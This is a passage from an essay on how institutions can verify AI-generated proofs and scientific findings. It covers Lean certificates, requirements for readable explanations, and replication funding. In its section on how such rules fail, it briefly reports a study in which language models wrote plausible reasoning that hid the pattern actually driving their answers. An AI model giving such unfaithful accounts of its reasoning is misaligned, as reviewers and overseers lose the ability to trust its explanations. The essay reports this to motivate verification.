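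For software, the certificate can be a Lean proof about what the program does. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean. The AI then proved that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and decompressing the result gives back the original. An archive of scientific data might want this guarantee, which testing sample files could not provide.

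But a pair of programs that left every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. As in mathematics, someone has to decide whether the statement captures what the user needs. That is harder if AI writes the statements too. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) applied an almost fully automatic system to three existing programs. Lean accepted more than 1,200 of the system's theorems, and the work exposed bugs in a drone's autopilot software. The bugs show that the system is useful, but the number of theorems is little evidence of safety unless an engineer has confirmed that the theorems cover the properties that matter.

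Empirical arguments can also be written as proofs from stated assumptions. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) had AI agents build a model for a question, list the assumptions and derive an answer in Lean. Lean's kernel checked the derivation, and a scientist read only the assumptions, definitions and conclusions and could send the work back. Two agents, based on different companies' models, each did four tasks, such as predicting how fast a cup of coffee cools and estimating the number of fish in a lake.

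Both agents reached correct answers with accepted proofs on all four tasks. The eight proofs had 2,277 lines in total, of which the scientist had to read 292, or about 13%. The scientist's effort probably fell by less than 87%, because the assumptions are the hardest part to judge and the scientist sometimes rejected them. One of the fish models needed six rounds of human review. The tasks were closer to textbook exercises than to research, so the study shows that the method can work but not how well it would work in a laboratory.

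Another task shows what the kernel can't settle. A box holds 50 balls, and someone draws ten, all black. Across similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent has to give the chance that the next ball is black, but that depends on the full distribution of black balls across boxes, and the question gives only the average and standard deviation. If the number of black balls follows a common smooth distribution (the beta-binomial), the chance is about 82%. Another possibility is that about 14% of boxes contain only black balls, while half of the rest contain 35 black balls and half contain 36. The average is then the same and the standard deviation almost the same, but the chance is about 96%.

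The second distribution is contrived, but Lean would accept a correct derivation of either answer. To choose between them, someone has to know about the boxes or open a few more. Medvedev and colleagues accept this limit. They note that scientific theories generalise from observations, and that no amount of data can formally prove a generalisation without further assumptions, such as a probability model.

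The proof also assumes that the data are correct. If a technician has swapped the labels on two samples, the kernel will still confirm that the conclusion follows from the recorded values. Someone would have to go back to the samples or repeat the experiment to find the mistake.

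## Requiring an explanation that people can follow

An institution that receives a machine-made proof can accept a machine-checkable certificate alone, require a derivation that people can follow, or require both. The certificate is usually better evidence that the theorem is true, but people may learn nothing from it about why. Kevin Buzzard, who helped check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what the proof is. Philosophers began arguing about such cases almost fifty years ago, over a theorem about colouring maps.

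### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976. They imagined the smallest map that needs five colours and listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions, at least one of which such a map must contain. They then showed that none of these arrangements can occur in it, because for each one there is a smaller map whose four-colouring can always be turned into a four-colouring of the whole. So no map needs five colours. People could follow this strategy, but checking the arrangements took a computer about 1,200 hours, and nobody could repeat that work by hand.

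In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, formalizable and surveyable. A proof is surveyable if a mathematician can look over the whole argument and check it. Appel and Haken's argument for the four-color theorem fails this test. Mathematicians accepted its key step on the basis of computer output, trusting the computer much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the meaning of "proof" and letting a kind of experiment into mathematics.

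Paul Teller (1980) replied in *Computer Proof* that people need surveyability to check a proof, but it isn't part of what makes something a proof. On his view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs but didn't change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980), in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof*, denied that the experimental element was new. They argued that anyone who relies on a long calculation, even one done by hand, makes the empirical assumption that whoever did it made no mistakes. Tyler Burge (1998) went further in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*. He compared relying on a computer to taking another person's word, which people may normally do without first collecting evidence that the person is reliable. He concluded that someone who learned a theorem from a computer could still know it a priori, that is, without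 resting the belief on experience.

These replies are fairly convincing about correctness, and they became stronger in 2005, when Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, another proof assistant, and removed most of the remaining doubt. But the replies don't help someone who wants to use the method on another problem. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and reflected a wish to understand it. The New Indian Express quotes his view that mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, rather than by a quota of theorems.

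Thurston also described what happened to a field when he proved theorems faster than others could absorb them. In the 1970s he solved many problems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His papers assumed background that few readers had, and mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject because they thought he was finishing it. Within a few years most people had left, although he thought plenty of interesting questions remained. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he spent much more time teaching others his methods, and that field grew. This is one person's account of two fields, so it is weak evidence about cause, but it is a close precedent for the worry that AI will drive researchers out of a field by solving its problems without explaining how.

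### How the Annals handled the Kepler conjecture

The Annals of Mathematics had to decide what to do with Hales's proof when no formal version existed. Robert MacPherson, one of its editors, told Hales that the referees could not certify the proof, and never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal still published a shortened account of the argument in 2005, and another journal published a fuller version the next year.

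The editors also adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs of exceptional importance. The human part of such a proof reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, and referees check it in the traditional way. For the computer part, referees examine how the authors guarded against rounding errors, programming mistakes and faulty hardware, but need not check it line by line. The authors supply the code, its output and enough documentation to understand both. The policy thus requires a derivation only for the part that contains the ideas and allows a weaker check for the rest.

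Hales had meanwhile started Flyspeck, the project that produced the formal proof. Before the coding could go far, he had to rewrite the argument as a book, in steps small enough for other people to translate. The rewriting exposed errors in the original, which he and his colleagues corrected. The finished proof had around 500,000 lines, according to The Indian Express. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a later version of the same technique, called a blueprint, which maps every formal statement in a proof and how the statements depend on one another. A blueprint for the prime number theorem let software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend each take on one piece.

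When people write formal proofs, they need a readable account first. AI has removed that need because it can produce code that no person has planned.

| Theorem | Machine-checkable certificate | Derivation that people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 2005 | Only the part that reduces the problem to a computation |
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | Only the part that reduces the problem to a computation |
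| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2026 | 1995 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | Still incomplete in December 2026 |

A rule requiring a complete derivation that a person can check would exclude the first two theorems, which mathematicians accept, while one requiring only a certificate would have excluded Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades. A workable rule therefore has to require less than a full derivation, or different things in different cases.

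### What mathematicians asked for in 2026

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposing such a rule. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met in Leiden in September 2025, and a working group of 16 then wrote the text, which they published in June 2026. By then, journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

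The Declaration asks mathematical organizations and non-profit funders to hold automated results to standards that match the risks. It suggests that these "might include" human descriptions of central arguments, formal verification when appropriate, cross-checks between theory and computation, or outside review before submission. It doesn't say how detailed a description should be or who decides whether it is good enough. It does give a useful test of transparency, that understanding an argument should not in principle require proprietary knowledge or equipment.

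The International Mathematical Union, the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society and the initiative that supports Lean's library Mathlib have all endorsed the Declaration. So has an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, which calls the recommendations intentionally modest. Endorsement doesn't bind a society to any rule, since the Declaration invites each to add its own provisions. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* reports that Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, supports the Declaration because he sees human understanding as the goal of mathematical research.

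On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Scholze and Terence Tao, published a letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett's *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026) links the letter to AI's solution of a famous problem the week before. The medallists call problem-solving a proxy for conceptual understanding. They complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work (Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes the letter at length). They do not reject the use of AI (ABC Color, *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos*, 2026).

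In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have never digested, and that no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups. Building on verified machine proofs would extend that practice. This is a good argument for letting people use such theorems, but a weaker one against asking for explanations, because each part of the original classification once had somebody who understood it and could answer questions.

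M. Levent Doğan of LMU Munich, who wrote the other response, agrees that understanding matters more than results but finds the letter evasive. He argues that universities and journals have rewarded producing papers for decades, so mathematicians can hardly blame machines for becoming good at it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford says he wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics but sees no merit in keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. His position is consistent with requiring explanations, but not with banning AI solutions.

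### The dispute over the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge wrote in his note of 20 November that he was releasing only Lean code because Claude's English explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many outlets repeated the figure as fact. Three days later he said it had been a joke and apologized for the confusion, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He had really released only the code because he didn't want a sloppy AI write-up attached to this problem and didn't think he could produce anything readable himself.

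Alpöge did sketch the idea behind the claimed proof, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument. He wrote that his account of them, which came from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

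The Algorithmic Bridge collects mathematicians' reactions to the proof's release. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal said that Alpöge should have prepared an explanation people could understand before announcing anything. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the release left the question "why?" unanswered. Tao said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it, but that there is at least a human author to consult. James Maynard of Oxford was delighted that someone had solved the problem, but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI.

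An earlier result suggests that the critics were missing an explanation, even a flawed one, that would let them begin to judge what was new. In October OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, with a 199-page explanation that its model had written. Researchers complained about how badly AI explains its arguments, but by late November the explanation had let them find many familiar ideas in the proof, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford could say that the model had combined things people had only toyed with. He could offer only a first impression of Alpöge's proof, that the ingredients looked completely different.

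On the other hand, publishing the code at once let other people start explaining it. By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein had written a second, 265-page version of a readable account with help from three AI systems. It still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Luke Sernau's team at Anthropic released a version of the code arranged for readability, about 300,000 lines long, alongside their more compact one. Alpöge had written that he expected others to simplify the argument massively, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. If he had waited until he could write the proof up properly, all this work would have started later. He says that as a student he took nearly ten years to write up some theorems, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*.

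The critics seem right that the explanation is part of the job, and Alpöge's defenders seem right that authors shouldn't have to hold back the certificate until the explanation is ready. An institution can satisfy both by letting authors post a certified proof immediately but withholding publication or prizes until someone has explained it. The most famous problem in mathematics attracts volunteers to do the explaining, but if an author posts unexplained code for an obscure lemma, probably nobody else will ever explain it, so for ordinary results the author has to.

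Requiring both a formal proof and an explanation that people can follow is feasible for smaller results. Anthropic describes an earlier finding about the zeta function, which Claude reached after someone asked it to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied the work until they understood how it related to earlier research, while Claude and another member of staff wrote a Lean proof. Few research groups have number theorists available to do this, but a company that produces such results can hire them.

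### The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules

The institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022) set three conditions for considering one. A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, must have published the solution, two years must have passed since publication, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute may then appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. The board adopted these rules in 2018, and they were still on the institute's website in late November 2026 (*Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*). If a journal published Alpöge's proof in January 2027, he could not win before January 2029.

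The rules mention neither AI nor readability. Referees would normally expect a paper they could read, but the institute may relax its conditions on where a solution is published if experts advise that the solution is likely to be correct, and experts could easily give that advice about a Lean proof. The institute could therefore accept a Lean proof without an explanation if it judged that mathematicians had accepted the proof. It may count articles, conferences and awards as evidence of acceptance, but these could show that people believe a proof without showing that they understand it.

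Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules predate AI and that the institute hasn't decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that no journal had published a complete readable account by December.

The only Millennium Prize awarded so far provides a precedent. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, in terse papers that he never sent to a journal. Three teams of mathematicians spent years writing out the details. The institute offered him the prize in 2010, which he declined. The person who finds a proof therefore doesn't have to write the full explanation, as long as somebody does. But Perelman understood his own argument and had lectured on it, so the teams started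 from much more than code.

### What a readable derivation means outside mathematics

In physics, a readable derivation usually leads from accepted laws to the prediction. Suppose a model predicts how long planets take to orbit the Sun. A technique called symbolic regression can replace the model with a formula. The program tries many combinations of simple operations and keeps those that fit the data well without becoming long. Given data on the inner planets, it might return

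T = a^1.5

where T is the period in years and a is the distance from the Sun as a multiple of the Earth's. Anyone can test this on a planet the program never saw. Neptune is 30.07 times as far away as the Earth, so the formula gives 164.9 years, and the true figure is about 164.8.

The formula alone is only a pattern, but a physicist can derive it. For a circular orbit, the Sun's gravitational pull per unit of mass, GM/a², must equal the acceleration that keeps the planet on its circle, 4π²a/T². Rearranging gives T² = 4π²a³/GM, so T grows as a^1.5. Other physicists can dispute each step, and the derivation also shows when the formula will fail, for instance near a second star. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, did something similar with real data. They trained a neural network on 30 years of movements in the solar system, then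 used symbolic regression to extract Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they knew which law they were looking for and had built some of Newton's other laws into the network.

Chemists could ask for a proposed reaction mechanism, with intermediate compounds that a laboratory can look for. Medicine seldom has a law to start from, so a readable derivation would more often be a simple model whose parts doctors can inspect. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One readable model had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to send low-risk patients home would have endangered those with asthma. A neural network had predicted deaths more accurately,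 but the researchers decided against using it because they couldn't see what else it might have learned.

A readable explanation is less important when a prediction is easy to test. If a model proposes a hundred catalysts and a laboratory can try them all in a week, the experiment is better evidence than any explanation. The case for requiring an explanation is strongest when people must act on a prediction before they can test it, or use it in conditions unlike those in the data.

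### How the rule can fail

The most serious failure is a fluent explanation that doesn't match the real argument. For example, the Lean code that Hansen's team examined gives readers no assurance about the argument in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, because the two don't match. A mathematical explanation can be a valid proof even if it doesn't match the way the AI found the result, but referees then have to check that proof without relying on the certificate.

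The mismatch is harder to detect with a prediction. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models tended to choose A on new questions too, and wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned the pattern. Those models are long out of date, but someone reading only their reasoning could not have discovered the real cause. Formulas can mislead in the same way. The expression x − x³/6 matches sin x to within 1% up to x = 1, but at x = 3 it gives −1.5 when the right answer is 0.14. If a model computed sin x, someone who took the expression for the model's real rule would badly misjudge what it does outside that range.

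For proofs, a blueprint reduces the risk by tying each step of the explanation to a formal statement. A referee can then check a sample of the steps. If four of an explanation's 40 steps don't match the code, checking ten at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one mismatch.

The other problem is that checking explanations takes expert time. Vaishnavi Sundararajan of the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, told The Indian Express that nobody should burden researchers with a flood of unverified proofs and expect them to do the cross-checking unpaid. A rule that requires explanations can make this worse, since an AI can write a 200-page explanation in minutes and a referee still has to read it. Suppose a field receives 200 such papers a year and a referee needs ten days to check each full derivation. Checking them all would take 2,000 days, or about nine specialists working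 full time. If the rule covers only the central argument and a referee can follow that in a day, the total falls to 200 days, less than one full-time post. These figures are invented, but the scope of the rule clearly affects the expert time needed more than anything else does.

### Possible wordings

A rule that applied only to AI-assisted papers would depend on disclosure, which is rare. It is simpler to apply the rule to any proof that is too long to referee by reading, whoever or whatever wrote it. A mathematics journal could use this wording:

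If referees cannot check a proof by reading it, the authors must supply a formal proof and an explanation of the central argument. A specialist must be able to follow the explanation without running software or using a proprietary model. For each main step, the authors must cite the formal statement that establishes it. They may leave routine cases and calculations to the formal proof.

The four-colour theorem would pass now that it has a formal proof, provided that its authors linked the two. Alpöge's proof would have to wait for an account like Rubinstein's. Someone must judge whether a specialist can follow the account, and a simple test is to have one referee write a page explaining the argument in their own words. If the referee can't write that page, the paper goes back to the authors.

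A preprint server has no referees, so it could use a label:

> Independent software has accepted a formal proof of this result, but no named person outside the project has yet confirmed an explanation of it.

The label would let people use the theorem at once while showing that the explanation is still missing. For predictions in the natural sciences and medicine, a journal could require the following:

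> Authors who recommend acting on a model's prediction outside the conditions in which they tested it must explain why they expect it to hold there. They must also report how closely the explanation reproduces the model's predictions on data that was not used to develop either the model or the explanation, and name an observation that would show that the explanation is wrong.

The asthma case shows why the last requirement matters. If the researchers had explained the pattern by saying that asthma protects people from pneumonia, they could have said that a higher death rate among asthma patients who received ordinary care would refute that explanation.

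## Paying for independent replication

A journal can ask authors to name an observation that would prove them wrong, but someone still has to make that observation. In experimental science that usually means replication, and few researchers can afford to repeat a study without a grant. Past attempts suggest that replication would uncover many failures. De Bruïne's *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* cites a 2012 report by scientists at the drug company Amgen, who had followed up 53 breakthrough papers as possible starting points for new drugs and confirmed the findings of only six. A funder of replications has to decide who picks the findings, who repeats the studies, what counts as success and who sees the results.

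### Choosing the findings

NIH began by offering to pay for replications of scientists' own work. In July 2024, it opened its Replication to Enhance Research Impact Initiative to people with grants from its Common Fund, which supports projects that cut across its institutes (NIH, 2024). In October, NIH's *Notice of Special Interest (NOSI)* (2024) extended the offer to most other NIH grant holders. Applicants proposed a preclinical study, meaning laboratory or animal research that comes before human trials. They had to supply its protocols and any unique materials, which in practice limited them to their own studies.

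The non-profit Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* argues that relying on volunteers selects the wrong studies. Researchers whose work is careless or fraudulent are the least likely to volunteer it, so the money goes to those who already worry about quality. This objection is sound if the aim is to find errors, but weaker if the aim is to confirm a result before someone acts on it. For example, one of the projects in NIH's *Funded Research* repeats a gene-editing treatment for liver disease in primates, and a second success would matter to anyone planning a human trial.

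The Dutch Research Council, the first national funder to offer replication grants, selected projects by the importance of the original research instead. *Replication studies in the Netherlands* (Derksen, Meirmans and colleagues, 2024) describes its three calls from 2017 to 2019. Every project had to repeat "cornerstone research", meaning work with substantial consequences for theory or policy. The council funded 24 projects; 22 collected new data and two reran the original analysis. This rule doesn't depend on the original authors' confidence in their work, though applicants could still pick the cornerstone studies that were easiest to repeat.

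NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, also wants scientists to nominate targets. *If Most Research Publications are Just Wrong, is that a Disaster?* (Taubes, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said that he did not want the government to decide which ideas to replicate. NIH has tried paying for nominations, awarding up to $5,000 to each of 20 winners who identified research in need of replication (NIH, 2026). One winner, Scott Handley of Washington University in St. Louis, pointed to a study, cited 1,800 times, of gut microbes in children with Crohn's disease. The study recorded five kinds of treatment but never tested their effects. Testing them would be worthwhile, but it would extend the study rather than replicate it, so a funder would have to sort the nominations.

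The remaining option is to draw findings at random, which is the only way to learn how often a whole literature replicates. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent attempt in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, part of a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. They drew 1,500 eligible papers from 2009 to 2018 by stratified random sampling, but started work on only 198 and finished 164. Whether a study got done depended on its cost and on finding a team with the right skills, so even a random draw ends up favouring studies that are easy to repeat. Psychology made up 24.6% of the eligible papers and 35.4% of the finished ones, while education fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

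### Doing the work

The original team knows best how to repeat its own experiment, but it also has the most to lose if the result does not replicate. NIH therefore pays a contractor to do the experiments, while the original laboratory prepares materials and answers questions (NIH, *NOT-RM-24-013 FAQs*). NIH chose Emory University in Atlanta as the contractor, which has a primate centre and facilities for growing brain tissue.

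A contractor is more neutral but depends on the original team's help. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which reported in 2021, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. None of the 193 was described fully enough for the project to write a protocol without asking the authors, and about a third of the authors gave little or no help. A funder can avoid some of this trouble by requiring its ordinary grant holders to deposit full protocols and keep samples before anyone proposes to replicate their work.

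Several laboratories can also repeat the same experiment, which helps to distinguish a false finding from a quirk of one laboratory. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative did this with more than 50 laboratories, which carried out 143 replications of common types of biology experiment. An independent committee judged only 97 of these valid, covering 47 experiments. The original finding held up in 15% to 45% of cases, depending on the criterion. Since the committee rejected about a third of the replications, a funder evidently has to check the replicators' work as well.

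It helps if experts review the protocol before the work starts. Tyner and colleagues used the original materials where they could and had other researchers review each plan in advance. Some design choices have no obvious answer. If a 2009 experiment showed Americans a picture of President Obama, a replication today could use Obama or the current president, depending on what the original was meant to test. The original authors should see the plan and comment by a fixed date, so that they can't block the study by not answering and have less room to object to the design after an unfavorable result. Registering the protocol also stops the replicators from changing the analysis later.

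It is harder to decide how closely a replication should follow the original study. The Dutch scheme required replications that collected new data to use the original protocol. Derksen and colleagues, many of whom had carried out these replications, concluded that it is often necessary to improve parts of the original design. A strict copy repeats the original's mistakes, but if the design is changed, critics can blame any difference in results on the changes. Where the finding is important enough, a funder could pay for both a strict copy and an improved version.

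### Deciding what counts as success

Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from the 164 papers. Their main criterion for replication was a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, and 55.1% of the claims met it. When they gave each paper equal weight, the figure was 49.3%. They also applied 12 other criteria, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across all 13.

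An invented example with typical numbers shows how the measures can give different results for the same replication. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies, with a median of 206 participants, and 0.10 in the replications, with a median of 545. A replication that finds a correlation of 0.10 among 545 people is statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.02), so it succeeds by the main criterion. But its 95% confidence interval, about 0.02 to 0.18, excludes the original 0.25, so it fails by another measure. Pooling the two studies gives a significant correlation of about 0.14, so it succeeds by a third.

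The first measure may satisfy someone who only wants to know whether an effect exists. A health service deciding whether a treatment is worth its price needs to know the size of the effect, so it should care more about the second. The funder should therefore choose the measure to suit the decision, and fix it before the results arrive. NIH's *R3PEATS*, a plan for a much larger replication programme, proposes fixing the measure in advance for each experiment.

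Shrinking effects also raise the cost of replication, because smaller effects take more participants to detect. A study needs about 123 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25. To detect 0.10 equally often, it needs about 783, more than six times as many. If the funder pays for 123 people and the true correlation is 0.10, the replication will miss it about four times in five, and readers may conclude that there is no effect. Underfunded replications can therefore discredit findings that are real but smaller than first reported.

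Some social psychologists reject failed replications as evidence of error. They argue that the same procedure can affect people differently in another time or place, so a failure is uninformative without a theory of why the results differ. This may be right for some studies, but it is a poor general defence, because a finding that holds only in one place and year is of little use to anyone else. It is still a good reason not to withdraw a claim after a single failure, and Tyner and colleagues also warn against doing so.

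### Getting the results into the record

The NIH scheme requires the original investigator's consent before anyone can publish a replication's methods or results. This may persuade nervous scientists to take part, but it badly weakens the evidence. Suppose four of eight replications succeed, and the investigators consent to publishing all four successes but only one failure. Readers then see a success rate of 80%, when the true rate is 50%. NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026) lists eight completed replications as an outcome of earlier work but doesn't report how many confirmed the original findings.

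The simplest remedy is to make publication a condition of the grant and give the original authors a right of reply. The replicators also need somewhere to publish. Derksen and colleagues note that since 2018 Royal Society Open Science has guaranteed to publish replications of studies that first appeared there. Bhattacharya has suggested that NIH could create a journal for replications and negative results. A link from the original paper probably matters more than a new journal, since someone who finds the original may never search for its replications.

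### What ten million dollars buys

The programmes differ greatly in size and in what they pay for.

| Programme | Money | Who proposes the finding | Who repeats it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH supplements, 2024 | Up to $50,000 in direct costs per project for the original laboratory; the contractor is paid separately | The original laboratory | Emory University | Eight replications completed |
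| NIH Replication Prize, 2026 | Up to $850,000 in total | Entrants | Nobody yet for the ideas; 15 larger prizes reward existing practice | 35 prizes awarded |
| R3PEATS, proposed | $161.71 million over five years, including $74.4 million for replication centres | Outside scientists, with review by an expert committee | Four multi-site centres | Deferred in May 2026; back on the agenda in September |
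| Dutch Research Council, 2017–2019 | €3 million | Applicants, who must choose "cornerstone research" | Research teams | 24 projects funded |

The Dutch projects cost an average of €125,000 each. The Netherlands has continued to fund replication, and VU Amsterdam reports that 27 applicants won grants in a later call.

R3PEATS would be by far the largest of these programmes, but its approval has been delayed. NIH's *R3PEATS* outline of January 2026 proposed spending $100 million of its $175 million (57%) on replication centres. After NIH's advisers asked for more attention to rigorous research practices and incentives, and for broader participation by individual laboratories, a revised version reduced the centres' share to 46%. *NIH Council of Councils Discusses Emerging Priorities* (Neely, 2026) reports that in May the advisers still had doubts about feasibility and measurable outcomes, and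 voted to defer the plan. NIH's *Council of Councils Meeting* (2026) listed another revision for a vote on 10 September.

NIH's $50,000 covers only the original laboratory's preparation for a replication, so $10 million would pay to prepare 200 replications but not to run them. The table below assumes that each experiment itself costs another $150,000 and that the field produces 20,000 findings a year. Both figures are invented. The last row also assumes that only 50 of every 193 planned experiments get done, as in the cancer project, and that the rest still use up their preparation money.

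| Assumption | Cost per completed replication | Replications for $10 million | Share of a year's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 covers everything | $50,000 | 200 | 1% |
| The experiment costs another $150,000 | $200,000 | 50 | 0.25% |
| The same, but most plans fall through | about $343,000 | 29 | about 0.15% |

If AI doubles the number of findings, all the percentages in the last column halve. A funder with any plausible budget could replicate only a small fraction of the findings, so most of the benefit has to come from choosing the right ones to replicate.

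Suppose that people are about to act on 400 of the 20,000 findings, for instance by starting a clinical trial, and that half of those 400 would not replicate. A random sample of 50 findings would include one of the 400 on average, so it would catch an average of 0.5 failures that would have misled someone. If the funder instead chose all 50 from the 400, it could expect to catch about 25. Even if its advisers were wrong half the time about which findings people will use, it could expect to catch 12 or 13, about 25 times as many as with the random sample.

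As a rough rule, replicating a single finding pays for itself if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the finding is wrong, *L* is what people would lose by relying on it if it is wrong, and *C* is the cost of the replication. If *p* is one half and *C* is $200,000, the finding is worth replicating if more than $400,000 depends on it. Many clinical trials cost far more than that. In practice the threshold should be somewhat higher, because a replication can give the wrong answer and people may not act on the result.

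A funder still needs to replicate some findings chosen at random. Targeted replications tend to fail at a different rate than replications across the whole literature would, so they can't show whether a field is improving. Spending perhaps a fifth of the budget on a random sample would give a rough idea of whether it is, and would also test findings that the experts wrongly consider safe.

### The A-Lab's new materials

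A dispute over a robotic laboratory shows where this model is poorly suited to AI-generated findings. In 2023 the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, claimed to have made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. It reported a success rate of 71%, which implies about 58 attempts. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the work on social media, then reanalysed it with Leslie Schoop. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) reports that Palgrave and Schoop concluded that none of the compounds was truly new, and that many of the claims came from reinterpretations or errors of analysis.

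The authors formally replied with a correction in Nature in 2026. According to Leonel da Silva and colleagues, it revised the paper's status and acknowledged its limitations. Their account needs some caution because it later cites what appears to be the same 2023 paper as an example of successful human oversight. But a formal correction is good evidence that the critics had found a real problem.

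The problem was in identifying the products. Chemists usually identify a powder by comparing its X-ray scattering pattern with the patterns expected from candidate structures, but two structures can give very similar patterns. For example, a predicted compound may have two metals in fixed, alternating positions, while a known compound contains the same metals mixed at random. Software that considers only the predicted compound may report a discovery when the powder is really the known one.

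An ordinary replication might have missed this. A contractor who followed the same recipe and used the same software would probably have made the same powder and misidentified it in the same way, and by most definitions the finding would have replicated. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication can share a faulty measure and so agree on a wrong interpretation. For AI-generated findings, a funder should therefore pay for an independent way of measuring the result, even if the rest of the replication matches the original study.

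The funder should also start with the data that already exist. Palgrave and Schoop were able to expose the problem without making any compounds. If an expert needs two days to reanalyse each compound, all 41 would take 82 days, but a random five would take only ten. If half of the 41 identifications had been wrong, those five would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one error. If the critics are right about all 41, checking any one would have revealed an error. Because a single automated process produced every claim, an error in one is a much stronger reason to doubt the others than it would be for 41 papers from 41 laboratories. The funder can then save the expensive laboratory work for compounds that survive the reanalysis.

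The 71% success rate depended on the same identifications, so it needs the same check. Defenders of the project can fairly say that it was meant to show that a robot can plan and carry out syntheses, which is useful even when the product is already known. Testing that ability would require giving the robot new targets and having independent chemists identify what it made. A funder can't arrange this without access to the system, so it should ask for access when it pays for the system to be built.

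The A-Lab paper drew attention because its claims were spectacular. Its critics seem to have acted on their own initiative, and even with that attention the correction took at least two years. A less prominent set of machine-made compounds might attract no critics. A small fund could pay an expert to spend two weeks reanalysing the results soon after a paper is published. This would cost far less than a full replication, so the same money could cover many more claims.

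### Programmes for AI-generated findings

NIH's plans cover part of this need. One suggested use of the R3PEATS centres is to test AI models on new datasets. A winner of the Replication Prize proposed that several laboratories test whether AI measurements of animal behaviour, now common in neuroscience, are consistent across conditions. Both would check an AI tool that many researchers use, which is probably better value than replicating the tool's outputs one at a time. This approach would not cover a company that releases thousands of findings from a model nobody else can run. A funder could ask such a company to pay for checks through a common pool, with the checkers choosing which findings to test and the company having no say.

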